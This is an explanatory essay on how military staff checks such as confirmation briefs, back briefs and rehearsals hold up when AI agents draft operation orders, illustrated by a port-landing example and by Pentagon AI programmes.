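# Doctrinal checks on military staff work when an AI agent does the drafting

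## How a military staff drafts and checks a plan

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who help a commander understand a situation, decide what to do and tell subordinate units to do it. Most of this help takes the form of staff products, which are documents or briefings such as an estimate of the enemy's strength, a plan or a set of slides for a decision meeting. The product that matters most to the troops is the operation order (OPORD), the commander's directive telling subordinates to carry out an operation.

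A mistake in an order can kill people who had no part in writing it, so armed forces check their orders and plans. Subordinates repeat an order back to the commander who gave it, units rehearse, and colleagues challenge the plan to find its weaknesses. These checks developed when people did the drafting, and a colonel who doubted a fuel figure could ask the captain who had calculated it.

US headquarters now have AI agents that can produce the same documents. An agent here is a system that runs on a language model and carries out a multi-step task, such as drafting an order from source documents, with little human direction between steps. The colonel can still ask about the fuel, but the officer who presents the figure may not have calculated it. In that case, how useful the answer is depends on what the colonel wanted to test.

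### Who writes what

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information a decision requires, as a War on the Rocks essay on AI in headquarters explains. Armies divide the work among sections. In a US joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, the J2 section handles intelligence, the J3 current operations, the J4 logistics and the J5 future plans, and a chief of staff directs them all. The US Army's field manual on staffs is FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2022).

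Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgement of the situation in its own field and its implications for the operation. The War on the Rocks essay treats the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work. It also reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of conclusions, a problem that predates AI.

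When a new mission arrives, the headquarters forms a planning group from its sections. The group does most of the drafting, and the commander makes decisions at set points. In an Army headquarters, the plans or operations officers usually assemble the main body of the order, while specialist sections write annexes on subjects such as intelligence, supply and communications. The commander is, at least in principle, personally responsible for the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that count as success. Even so, NATO's main planning manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), lists the design of the commander's initial intent as part of mission analysis, in which both the planners and the commander take part.

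The person who composed a text and the person who answers for it have often been different people, so it helps to distinguish their roles. The drafter is whoever or whatever composed the content. The answering officer is the human who presents or signs the product and is responsible for it. The receiver is the subordinate commander or unit that must carry out the order.

### From mission to order

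The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process, or MDMP. The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of doctrine guides, lists seven steps for it. US joint headquarters follow nearly the same order in the joint planning process. NATO's manual, reissued in June 2026, also lists seven steps.

| US Army step | NATO step | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Planning initiation | Planning timeline, first guidance, warning order to subordinates |
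| Mission analysis | Mission analysis | Restated mission, assumptions, risks, commander's initial intent |
| Course of action development | Course of action development | Several candidate ways of accomplishing the mission |
| Course of action analysis and wargaming | Course of action analysis | Refined candidates, with tasks set out by time and unit |
| Course of action comparison | Course of action validation and comparison | A staff recommendation |
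| Course of action approval | Commander's course of action decision | The commander's choice and refined intent |
| Orders production | Operation plan development | The plan or order |

When levels of command plan one after another, NATO's manual advises each headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time to reach the commander's decisions, so that the levels below can plan and prepare. With 72 hours available, the top headquarters may take up to 24. The next level may take up to 16 of the remaining 48, which leaves 32 for all the levels below it.

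Most of the reasoning enters during mission analysis. The planners establish what the higher commander wants, what limits apply, what they know and what they must assume. Under NATO's manual, they work in three columns. The first holds a fact, the second a deduction from it (so what?), and the third a conclusion about what the force can or should do. In the manual's example, the seaports where the force will land can handle only limited traffic. The planners deduce that the ports will not serve for the rapid deployment of large heavy forces, and conclude that units able to enlarge port capacity must go in first and that the force needs alternative ports. Where facts are missing, the planners may make an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a critical problem such as an enemy capability.

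The staff then briefs the results to the commander, who, by validating them, takes ownership, in NATO's phrase, of the mission, the outline design of the operation and the overall management of risk. From that briefing on, the commander is answerable for an analysis that the planning group wrote.

Next the planners develop courses of action (COAs), each a possible way to accomplish the mission, described in enough detail that the commander can compare it with the others. They test each COA for viability, wargame it against the enemy's likely moves, and recommend one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another, or ask for a new one. The staff then turns the chosen COA into a plan or an order, with annexes that set out what each unit must do and when.

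Each document in the sequence builds on the one before. A bad deduction about the ports in the second step carries through to the landing schedule in the seventh, where it appears as a line in a table without the reasoning behind it.

In practice, staffs have often done less than this doctrine requires. The foreword to an Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that over a decade deployed units and trainers had observed a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail, and that units short of time often omit steps. A later handbook, the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, still aims to reverse negative trends that observers saw in exercises. Any judgement of how agents affect the checks has to start from the fact that tired people already skip some of them.

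### Where the checks fall

US and NATO headquarters commonly use six checks, three mostly before the commander signs and three after. A red team, a group assigned to challenge a plan's assumptions and reasoning, is most useful between mission analysis and the commander's choice of a course of action, while the plan can still change. A murder board is a session shortly before an important briefing in which colleagues question the briefer as harshly as the real audience might. The chief of staff reviews a product before it reaches the commander, under the rule of completed staff work that a superior should receive a finished solution needing only approval or disapproval.

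Subordinate leaders give the commander a confirmation brief right after they receive the order, to show that they understood it. Later, in a back brief, they tell the commander how they intend to accomplish their part. The last step before the operation is a rehearsal, in which leaders or whole units go through the planned actions in sequence.

The viability tests, the wargame and the commander's decision check the plan too, from inside the planning sequence.

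### Product, drafter, receiver

These practices check different things, though in nearly all of them somebody talks about a plan while somebody senior listens. A product check examines the document, a drafter check examines the understanding of whoever wrote it, and a receiver check examines the understanding of whoever must execute the plan.

NATO's port example shows how the three checks differ. Suppose the order lands a port-opening unit on the first day and the heavy brigade on the fifth. A reviewer who checks that the schedule fits the port's capacity is doing a product check, which works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the schedule. A reviewer who asks the planner why the brigade waits until day five, and what would change if a second port became available, is testing the drafter. A commander who asks the port unit's leader what the brigade is waiting for is testing the receiver.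 The leader can pass without having seen the analysis, by understanding that the whole landing depends on the work at the quay.

A single event can do more than one of these jobs. In a decision briefing, the commander looks at the slides and also watches how the briefer handles a question. When humans did the drafting, the jobs overlapped because a product was some evidence about its author. To write a sound three-column analysis of the ports, an officer had to think about the ports or copy from somebody who had. A reviewer who found the paper good could usually assume safely that some officer could defend it and would notice when the facts changed.

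That assumption is no longer justified when an agent drafts the paper, because the paper may be as good or better without any human having made the deduction. The War on the Rocks essay describes the officer's job as shifting from building the analysis to questioning it, and argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. The essay gives no measurements to support this.

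Commanders have always signed orders they did not write, and plenty of staff officers have briefed a predecessor's slides after an hour's reading. If the officer answering questions already understood the plan only second-hand, using an agent to draft it does, to some extent, change less than it seems to, especially for checks that only ever questioned that officer. But when officers drafted the plan, someone in the headquarters understood it first-hand, and a persistent questioner could reach that person. An agent will also give reasons when questioned, but a reviewer needs evidence beyond how sensible they sound to know whether they account for what is in the draft.

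### Four uses of an agent

How a check fares also depends on whose work the agent took over.

A headquarters may have an agent draft the order it sends to subordinate units. The recipients are still human, so a check on their understanding serves the same purpose as before. The difficulty is at the headquarters. When a subordinate asks which of two conflicting tasks comes first, an officer there has to answer without having written the order.

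Alternatively, the subordinate uses an agent to write the unit's own plan in response. The commander wants the back brief to show how the subordinate thought the task through, but may only hear the subordinate read out a competent text.

An agent can also write the briefer's script and a list of likely questions with good answers. Senior officers have long judged whether briefers know their subject by whether they answer questions readily or flounder. Scripted answers make that signal less reliable, even when people wrote the entire plan.

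Finally, the agent may check the plan. It can criticise it as a red team would, run the wargame, or compare a subordinate's plan with the higher order line by line. Because it does not tire, it may well find contradictions that a tired human reader misses. But if the draft and the criticism come from the same model or rely on the same faulty data, they may agree because they share a mistake.

Some uses are worse in combination than alone. If a division and one of its brigades both draft with the same model, the brigade's plan will probably echo the division's order closely. A commander hopes to hear that in a back brief, but here it would be poor evidence that the two commanders understand each other.

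### Agents in US headquarters

US staffs already have the tools for all four uses. The most widespread is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By April, all the Pentagon's armed services had adopted it as their preferred system (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 31 August, the department announced that it was adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Fortune, 2026). *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a recruiting-style poster inside the Pentagon that urges staff to use AI.

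The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the number of AI users rose from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune reported 1.7 million at the start of September, out of a workforce of about 3 million. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, attributes that figure to the Pentagon's top AI official. These counts are hard to compare. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counted more than 1.6 million users in late June, but that included everyone who had ever used the platform (CDAO, 2026). The 2 million figure covers a single week, yet it exceeds the 1.7 million total reported three weeks earlier. Either the new models attracted many more users or the officials were counting differently.

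Users also build their own agents, which is more telling for staff work. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 of them. By late June his office spoke of hundreds of thousands. Many are probably modest. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives examples such as agents that search the US Code or offer guidance on the law of armed conflict. Neither figure shows how many agents draft plans or orders. The same statement says that just over 30,000 people had received training, compared with 1.2 million users, or about one in forty.

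Agent Network supports commanders more directly. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action under human supervision. It is unclear how much of this works today, because CDAO describes a phased project that begins with a framework for agents, and the announcement refers to testing and evaluation in the future tense.

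The department stresses that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but this leaves open whether anyone in the headquarters could reconstruct how an option came to be on the list. The emphasis on speed also affects the checks. Under NATO's one-third rule, a headquarters gains 18 hours if its agent finishes in two hours a draft that used to take twenty. It can use that time to question the draft, give it to subordinates for rehearsal, or start the operation sooner. The announcement promises less time between spotting a development and acting on it, which suggests the operation would start sooner.

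Thunderforge comes closest to drafting orders. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and Scale AI is the main contractor. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the system is meant to draft operations plans, concept plans and operations orders and to wargame courses of action automatically, with the Pacific and European commands as its first users. The same system would therefore write the plan and run one of the tests on it. Tadross and Jonker (2026) go further in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a statement on Scale AI's own site. They foresee agents that run thousands of simulations overnight to stress-test assumptions and validate courses of action. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that the Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise,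 where the staff plays against a simulated enemy.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends networks and so differs from a planning staff, is already considering when a human should check an AI agent's work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said his task force asks this about each job it gives an agent. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that a human stays in the loop on all of these jobs for now.

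Evidence on what agents do for planning staffs is scarce and comes largely from interested parties. In October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a claim from the trade outlet Breaking Defense that planning teams using agentic AI completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. The item attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", omits the number of teams and the task, and then presents an eBook by Scale AI, which sells the technology. Until the tester publishes, the figure is best read as a vendor's claim. Even if accurate, the claim covers only speed and output quality. A team could improve on both and still be unable to explain the choices in its plan, such as why a heavy brigade lands on day five.

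## Confirmation briefs and back briefs

In the US Army, subordinate leaders must brief their commander at least twice before carrying out an order. They give a confirmation brief right after receiving the order to show what they understood, and a back brief after planning their own part to explain how they will do it. If an AI agent drafts a division's order, the confirmation brief still shows whether the subordinate understood it, but the back brief loses much of its value as evidence when an agent drafts the subordinate's plan.

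### What each brief covers

Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), subordinate leaders give the confirmation brief immediately after they receive the operation order. The brief should assure the commander that these leaders understand the commander's intent, the mission and the concept of operations (a general description of how the whole force will accomplish the mission). They must also understand their own unit's tasks, the purpose of each, and how their unit's mission relates to those of other units. Ideally the commander hears the brief in person, with selected headquarters staff present.

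In the port example, the leader of the port-opening unit would say that the task is to get the quay working and that its purpose is to let a heavy brigade unload there. The leader would also have to know that the brigade cannot come ashore until the quay is ready.

The U.S. Army guide takes its definition of the back brief from an edition of FM 6-0 older than the 2022 one. In a back brief, subordinates review with the commander how they intend to accomplish their mission. Unlike in a confirmation brief, they have had time to complete a plan. Leaders brief one after another, and each goes through the unit's actions from start to finish. A back brief takes fewer resources than any other kind of rehearsal, so it may be the only kind a hurried unit has time for. The guide calls for back briefs throughout preparation, and the early ones let the commander correct a misreading of the intent while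 the subordinate is still planning.

The second conversation is necessary because an order leaves some decisions to the subordinate. According to *Combat Orders Foundations*, a U.S. Marine Corps text for its basic officers' course, an order, unlike a command, implies discretion over the details of execution. A brigade commander can therefore repeat the order perfectly and still do something the division commander never expected.

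### How the names shifted

The Army took some time to separate the two briefs. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Types of Rehearsals*, in Newsletter 91-1, calls both back briefs. In the first, subordinates repeat to the commander what they must do and why, in the place where they received the order. In the second, they return to brief the commander after planning, ideally at a spot that overlooks the ground. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an Army manual on fire support, applies the same scheme to the officers who plan artillery fire.

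Army manuals of the period also differed on rehearsals in general. One from April 1992 listed six types, while another from September of that year described three levels. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* traces the confusion to a mixing of types with techniques. A type has its own purpose and place in the planning timeline, whereas a technique is a way of conducting the rehearsal, for example on a map or a terrain model. The U.S. Army's *FM 101-5*, published in May 1997, listed five types, with the confirmation brief first and the back brief second. The 2020 guide lists only four, still including the back brief, and treats the confirmation brief as a separate part of preparation.

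Under the 1997 manual, rehearsals were meant to let subordinates judge whether a plan was feasible and made sense. A confirmation brief seems unlikely to have done that, because none of its points, which were nearly the same as today's, concerned whether the order was right. The back brief suited the purpose better, since the U.S. Army manual told commanders to use it to find problems in their own concept of operations as well as in the subordinate's.

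The Marine Corps divides the work differently from the Army. In the Marine Corps University's *Confirmation Brief*, subordinate commanders give this brief after a transition brief and transition drills, which are part of handing a finished order from planners to those who will execute it. In a companion lesson, *Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that the confirmation brief shows how well subordinates understood the intent, their tasks and the links between units. It also helps the commander and staff find gaps in the plan, spot discrepancies between their plan and the subordinates' plans, and learn how the subordinates intend to accomplish the mission. An Army officer would expect to hear most of these last three things in a back brief.

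Usage outside the manuals is even looser. The Five Coat Consulting Group's *The Back Brief* uses the term to mean simply repeating the instructions as soon as the leader has finished speaking. A headquarters that wants to know how agents affect its briefs should therefore ignore the label and check whether the subordinate has made a plan yet.

### A wrong order, faithfully repeated

A confirmation brief checks the subordinate's understanding against the order, and this check doesn't depend on who drafted the order. If a division's agent drafts it and the brigade commander misreads the landing day, the division commander can catch the mistake as easily as with a captain's draft. The brief can also expose unclear wording. If the brigade commander and the leader of the port-opening unit give different accounts of who controls the quay, the text is probably at fault. The requirement to explain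 how the units' missions fit together helps reveal such conflicts.

These briefs can miss an error in an order that is clear and consistent. Suppose the division commander decided that the heavy brigade should land once the port-opening unit reports the quay ready, which the planners guessed would be day five. The agent writes that the brigade lands on day five. The brigade commander repeats this accurately, and the port unit's account fits with it. If the division commander remembers choosing a condition, the date will sound wrong and the brief will have caught a drafting error. But if the commander knows the landing plan only from reading the agent's draft, the brief won't reveal the error, and the ships will arrive on day five whether or not the quay is ready.

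The brief can catch a wrong order only if someone listening has formed an idea of what the order should contain without relying on the draft. Accurate repetition is evidence that the text reached the reader, but on its own it is little evidence that the text is correct, because a competent subordinate would repeat a wrong order about as accurately as a right one.

The commander learns little about whether an order is correct from hearing it repeated accurately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that subordinates accurately repeat a correct order 95 times in 100. They accurately repeat a wrong order 90 times in 100, because they occasionally object to something absurd in it. An accurate repetition then multiplies the odds that the order is correct by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the odds were 9 to 1 before the brief, they are 9.5 to 1 after it, so the probability that the order is correct rises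 from 90 to about 90.5 percent.

"I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard" (2022), an article by retired major general Doug Crissman, treats the commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the back brief as three linked communication techniques. The title presupposes a speaker who meant something and can compare it with what the listener reports hearing. Marine teaching similarly assumes that orders express the commander's will. When an AI agent words the order, the commander may hear a subordinate repeat phrases that express nobody's decision.

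Human staffs have the same problem to some extent, since an exhausted captain can replace a condition with a date as easily as an agent can. But the captain has usually heard the commander decide, or worked beside someone who has. Under doctrine, selected staff members attend the confirmation brief, and any who took part in the planning might notice that the date was only a guess.

How many such people remain depends on how much of the planning the agent took over. If officers did the mission analysis, argued over the courses of action and left only the writing-up to the agent, the headquarters still has them. If the agent also supplied the analysis and the options, there may be none. As a simple precaution, the commander could write down the intent and the few most important decisions before seeing any draft, and bring those notes to the brief.

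### When an agent writes the subordinate's plan

If an agent writes the division's order but the brigade does its own planning, the back brief remains a full check and is arguably more important, because the brigade's planners may be the first people to work through the landing in detail. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Scripts* says subordinates must have time to do their own planning before the main rehearsal, partly so they can resolve issues they find in the higher order. A brigade logistics officer calculating unloading times will want to know what happens if the quay isn't ready on time. That question could expose the error in the division's order that the confirmation brief missed, if someone at division can answer it.

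If the brigade gives its planning to an agent as well, nobody may ask the question. An agent could well notice if two annexes gave different landing dates. But if every annex gives day five, it has no reason to suspect that the division commander wanted a condition rather than a date, unless one of its source documents records the decision. A human planner with only the text would miss this too, but human planners also talk to their counterparts at division and may learn from them how firm the date is.

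The back brief also becomes weaker evidence of understanding, because it is meant to test a subordinate who wrote the plan. An officer who has planned the unloading of a brigade has had to reject other schemes and has learned where the timing is tight. If an agent wrote the plan, a coherent back brief may show only that the officer has read it.

The higher commander can still use the brief to check the plan itself, whoever wrote it. The commander can hear whether the plan serves the intent and whether two units are about to use the same road. The brief also shows whether the brigade commander knows the plan well enough to explain it to the battalions. A commander who hears several plans in one sitting can learn a good deal this way without testing whether the briefers wrote them.

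The Army has long asked for back briefs from people who did not write the plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends extra ones when new commanders or staff members arrive, and when people are tired. A new battalion commander, for example, may brief a plan that a predecessor wrote. The back brief therefore still has some use when an agent wrote the plan. It can show that an officer understands the plan, but it no longer shows that anyone thought it through.

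How much of the thinking the officer did also depends on what they asked of the agent. An officer who worked out the scheme and had the agent write it up did the thinking, while one who picked the best of three generated options did some of it. A commander cannot tell these cases apart by listening to a smooth briefing, so it makes sense to ask which parts the agent did.

Choosing the right briefer also helps. Under the fire support appendix, each company commander should hear a back brief from the company's own fire support officer before issuing the company's order, so the explanation comes from the specialist responsible for the fire plan. A division commander could similarly ask to hear from the brigade officer who directed the agent, as well as the brigade commander.

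### Scripts and automated listeners

A confirmation brief still works as a check when an agent wrote the order, but not when an agent writes the subordinate's answer. An agent can turn a long order into a fluent statement of intent, tasks and purposes within seconds, and reading that statement aloud does not show what the leader understood.

Until recently, the short interval between order and brief gave some protection against scripted answers, because officers had no time to get a good script from anyone. Under the 91-1 newsletter, subordinates stay where they received the order until they can state the mission, the intent, the concept, and their own role and timing. Now the interval protects the brief only if subordinates have no access to an agent while they wait.

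In a back brief, a script written by an agent does less harm if the subordinate made the plan. Officers have always briefed from notes, and an agent that tidies those notes hides little from the commander. But if the agent wrote both the plan and the script, the commander may be listening to reasoning that no officer in the brigade has examined.

An agent could also help the commander by comparing every subordinate plan with the order and with the other plans before the back briefs. The Marine Corps University lesson lists finding discrepancies between plans as one purpose of a back brief. If the agent had already done this, the commander could spend the meeting on questions. During a confirmation brief, an agent could transcribe what each leader says and flag any departure from the text of the order.

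In both cases, the agent checks what the receiver says against the order. When the brigade commander says "day five", the agent finds day five in the order and reports no discrepancy. This tests the receiver more carefully than before, but it doesn't catch the mistaken date in the order itself. If the higher commander also gives the agent the notes made before the draft existed, the agent has a good chance of noticing that the draft turned a condition into a date.

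### Questions, and briefs from memory

Commanders could require the brief from memory and ask questions that nobody has prepared for.

A leader who can state the intent, the unit's task and its purpose from memory, in his or her own words, has shown most of what the confirmation brief is meant to show. The Five Coat essay describes combined missions with the Afghan police and army in which units had to do this in three languages. Someone restating an order in another language has little chance to repeat its wording without understanding it.

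Maps also help. The Center for Army Lessons Learned suggests that a sergeant draw several sketch maps on butcher paper while the commander gives the order, so that subordinates can use them right away. Moving the unit's symbol across a bare sketch soon shows whether a leader knows where to be and when, and a page of good prose is little help in doing it.

None of this corrects the order itself. A leader who recites "day five" from memory is as wrong as one who reads it out.

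An officer can memorise a plan that an agent wrote, so reciting it in a back brief is weaker evidence that the officer understands it. The start-to-finish account that doctrine calls for is easy to memorise because it is a story. Questions test understanding better, particularly when the answer is not in the plan. The division commander might ask what the brigade would do if the quay could take only half the ships, or which other landing scheme it considered and why it rejected that one.

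How far such questions restore the check depends on what the commander needs to find out. If the commander wants to know whether the brigade commander can adapt the plan under pressure, a sound answer worked out on the spot is as good as one prepared the night before. If the commander wants to know whether anyone looked for the plan's weaknesses, a quick answer is weak evidence, because an able officer can give plausible reasons for a landing scheme without knowing that nobody compared the unloading times with the tides.

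Questioning also takes time and knowledge. Units short of time turn to back briefs because they are quick, and each further question makes them longer. The commander has to think of a question the subordinate's agent did not anticipate and then judge the answer. A commander whose own order came from an agent may be less able to do either.

The quality of these briefs matters more because many units do little other rehearsal. According to the 91-1 newsletter, 38 percent of the task forces that trained at the Army's combat training centers used back briefs as their only form of rehearsal. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Develop and Complete Plans or Orders* also says that company rehearsals are too often only back briefs. The 38 percent figure is decades old and does not measure how many errors the briefs caught.

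Even a full rehearsal may not repeat material from earlier briefs. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* describes a combined arms rehearsal at which leaders generally skip anything already covered in the order, the confirmation brief or the back brief, except the makeup and location of the forces. This saves time if the earlier briefs were sound, but if a leader read one from a script, a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the operation begins.

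### Handing the plan to the operations staff

Staff also have to explain the plan within the headquarters, because the officers who write it are usually not those who run the operation. The plans cell passes responsibility for the order to the current operations cell in what the 2020 guide calls the plans-to-operations transition. This is meant to ensure that the current operations cell fully understands the plan before execution starts. From then on, that cell answers subordinates' questions about the order and updates it through fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change part of an existing one.

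The planners hand over the plan with a briefing, ideally before the combined arms rehearsal. The briefing generally follows the format of the operation order and covers the mission, the intent of the two higher levels of command, the concept of operations and supply. It also covers decisions the commander may face during the operation, branches (prepared alternatives), sequels (operations that might follow), and unresolved questions and issues.

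The briefing resembles a confirmation brief in reverse because the people who know the plan do the talking, so it depends on a planner who can explain the plan. An agent can fill in every heading on the list, probably faster than a staff officer, but it is least certain to cover the open issues well. A planner remembers that the port survey was old and that the logistics officer doubted the fuel figure, even if the order mentions neither. An agent can report such doubts only if someone told it about them or if it recorded its own while drafting.

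Operations rarely follow the plan closely, so the reasons behind a plan stay useful for longer than its text. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, on planning in an army division, treats any plan or order as an interim product and judges a plan by whether it "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events". Suppose a brigade is waiting for day five because planners guessed that a blocked quay would be clear by then. If the quay is still blocked that day, an officer on shift who knows the reason for the date will hold the ships back. With only the order, the officer may assume that the date matters for another reason, such as an attack that depends on it.

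When the rehearsal leads to significant changes, the U.S. Army guide allows the plans cell to move a lead planner into the current operations cell, so that someone who knows the reasons for the order sits beside those who must change it. If an agent did the planning, the nearest equivalent is to keep the agent available, together with its source documents and a record of the deductions and assumptions it made while drafting. The record matters more than the agent's later explanations, because a reason the agent gives on day five may have had no part in the choice of the date. With the three-column analysis from NATO's manual, the operations officer could trace the date back to a fact about the port and check whether that fact still holds, even without a planner in the room, but only if the headquarters saved the analysis with the order.

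## Rehearsals

Leaders give back briefs one after another, so the commander has to rely on memory to notice when two of their plans conflict. In a rehearsal, the same leaders act out their plans together, usually by moving markers over a shared map while someone calls out the time. If two units need the same berth at the same hour, both markers end up on it. Participants can see the conflict even if no one can explain the text of the order. A rehearsal therefore depends less on the drafter than any other check does, though it depends heavily on what the participants know about their own units.

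### Types and times

The U.S. Army's 2014 edition of FM 6-0 describes rehearsals at length. The 2022 edition has replaced it, so some details may have changed. Rehearsals are now in Appendix C of the manual, according to the *Warfighter Handbook* (2025), a guide to doctrinal references. The 2014 edition lists three types of rehearsal besides the back brief.

In a combined arms rehearsal, infantry, artillery, engineers and other units fit their plans to one another. It normally takes place after the subordinate units have issued their own orders. A support rehearsal covers one or a few functions, such as artillery fire, casualty evacuation or supply. *CSS Rehearsals*, a guide to supply rehearsals, describes their central aim as matching logistics with time and space.

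A battle drill rehearsal practises a set procedure, such as a transport platoon's reaction to an ambush. It does not need a completed order from higher headquarters, so having an AI agent draft the order does not affect it.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned suggests one and a half to two hours for a brigade's combined arms rehearsal and one to one and a half hours each for the supply and fire support rehearsals, or three and a half to five hours in total. Each subordinate unit sends its commander and its operations, intelligence and fire support officers to the combined arms rehearsal, so the brigade's battalions are without most of their leaders during it.

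### From full dress to radio

A unit can run most of these rehearsals in several ways. The 2014 manual compares the techniques by relative cost.

| Technique | Who takes part | Time | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dress | Every soldier and system in the operation | The most of any technique | Ground like the real area, secured and cleared |
| Key leader, or reduced force | Leaders of the unit and its subordinate units | Less than full dress | The same ground as full dress |
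| Terrain model | Leaders the commander selects | Often spent mostly on building the model | A concealed site, ideally overlooking the real ground |
| Digital terrain model | Best for small units, more over a good network | Depends on the terrain data available | A tent or a room |
| Sketch map | Selected leaders | Less than a terrain model, more than a map | Less than a terrain model |
| Map | Selected leaders | Little preparation | Very little |
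| Network or radio | Any level of command with working equipment | Short with practised procedures, long without | Units can stay where they are |

The terrain model is the most popular rehearsal technique. The 2014 manual calls it difficult to use with several levels of command at once, but the Center for Army Lessons Learned had earlier recommended it for that purpose.

For agent-drafted plans, the important difference between rehearsal techniques is where the timings come from. In a full-dress rehearsal, a column of trucks actually moves, so the time it takes can be measured. In a map rehearsal, the column's commander states the time and may be reading it from a plan that an agent wrote. A map rehearsal can therefore reveal that two stated times conflict, but it can't reveal that a stated time is wrong unless someone present knows better. Full-dress rehearsals are hardest for large formations,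 which may have to adapt the plan to the available ground. The headquarters of these formations are the most likely to draft with agents, so the headquarters that use agents mostly rehearse on models and maps.

NATO forces have another reason to gather around a physical model. The 2014 manual warns that allied forces may have incompatible information systems or none at all, so a rehearsal over a US network could leave some allies out.

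### A combined arms rehearsal, step by step

Suppose the division from the port example rehearses its landing on a terrain model. Before the rehearsal, each subordinate unit finishes its order and sends division a copy with map overlays. The division staff stacks the overlays and removes the conflicts already visible on paper.

The chief of staff normally directs the rehearsal. After calling the roll, the chief checks that units due to join one another have done so, or will on schedule, and that their equipment is there. The chief then orients everyone to the model and sets a time scale. In the manual's example, ten minutes of rehearsal represent one hour of the operation. At that rate, a two-hour rehearsal covers twelve hours of the operation, and rehearsing the first five days of the landing would take twenty hours. So the commander has to choose which events to include, and here chooses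 the twelve hours around the heavy brigade's arrival.

The operations officer reads out the mission, the commander reads the intent, and the operations officer describes where friendly forces stand. The intelligence officer places markers for the enemy and describes its most likely course of action. The friendly commanders then place their own markers, each stating the unit's task, purpose and strength.

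The director now announces the first event on the execution matrix, a table of what should happen and when. The intelligence officer moves the enemy's markers, and the participants respond in an order the commander set beforehand. Subordinate commanders join the discussion when their task begins and leave when the task ends.

Lieutenant Colonel Darrell Fawley gives a more detailed speaking order in a U.S. Army article on the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, where he commanded a squadron. When the regiment rehearses a defence, the intelligence officer speaks as the enemy commander and announces an attack. Whoever would see the attack says so and explains how the report would be passed on. The artillery, aircraft, engineer, air defence and jamming specialists speak next, then the ground commander. The intelligence officer then estimates both sides' losses, which carry over into the next turn.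 Anyone without a part in that turn stays silent, and the regiment's commander asks questions such as how long a move will take.

In the division's rehearsal, the brigade commander moves the first troop ship to the berth at 0600 on day five, but the supply officer has already put a ship carrying the brigade's fuel there. Both followed the division's order, which gave each of them a day but didn't assign berths.

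The recorder, usually someone from the operations section, writes the conflict down. Commanders normally leave small problems until the end so that the rehearsal keeps moving, but the staff must settle anything that endangers the mission before the participants leave. The brigade's vehicles can't go far without fuel, so the commander decides that the fuel ship will unload first and the troop ship will wait six hours. The air defence officer points out that the troops will now start unloading at noon, just when cover over the port was due to end, and agrees to extend it. If the staff had worked only on paper, they might not have noticed this second problem until somebody reread the air defence annex.

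At a decision point, such as a report that the quay is blocked, the commander either continues with the plan or switches to a branch and gives the reason. After the main sequence ends, the director can reset the markers to the decision point and take the participants through a branch they have not yet rehearsed.

When the rehearsal ends, the recorder presents the unresolved problems to the commander, repeats every change the commander has ordered, and estimates when a written fragmentary order will follow. The changes already count as spoken orders. The staff writes them up and corrects the matrix, the subordinate commanders amend their own orders, and the chief of staff makes sure absent leaders hear about the changes.

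An agent could draft that fragmentary order from the recorder's notes within minutes. The new text would come after the rehearsal and so would be untested. But its recipients would be unusually well placed to catch a mistake, because they were in the room when the commander decided that the troop ship would wait six hours.

### Clashes without explanations

The rehearsal revealed the berth conflict by combining two facts that different people knew. Neither the brigade commander nor the supply officer had to know why the order gave day five, and no one had to ask the drafter. The markers would have collided whether a tired captain or an agent had left out the berth.

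The same method works for events much faster than a landing. In a sample script from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a task force approaches a gap in the enemy's obstacles. Its arrival triggers artillery fire on one target, an attack by four A-10 aircraft and new search zones for the radar that locates enemy guns. Each specialist names the trigger aloud, so the others can hear that shells and aircraft are due at the same moment and check whether their paths cross.

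A rehearsal may also catch the error that survived the confirmation brief, in which the order replaced a condition (the quay is ready) with a date (day five). Under the 2014 manual, the director defines the conditions required to move a unit at each decisive point. Someone therefore has to say what must be true before the brigade comes ashore, and the leader of the port-opening unit will probably mention the quay. That could restore the condition even if no one who heard the original decision is there. The rehearsal is less certain to catch the error if the port unit has planned to finish by day five, because its marker then arrives on time and the date looks sound.

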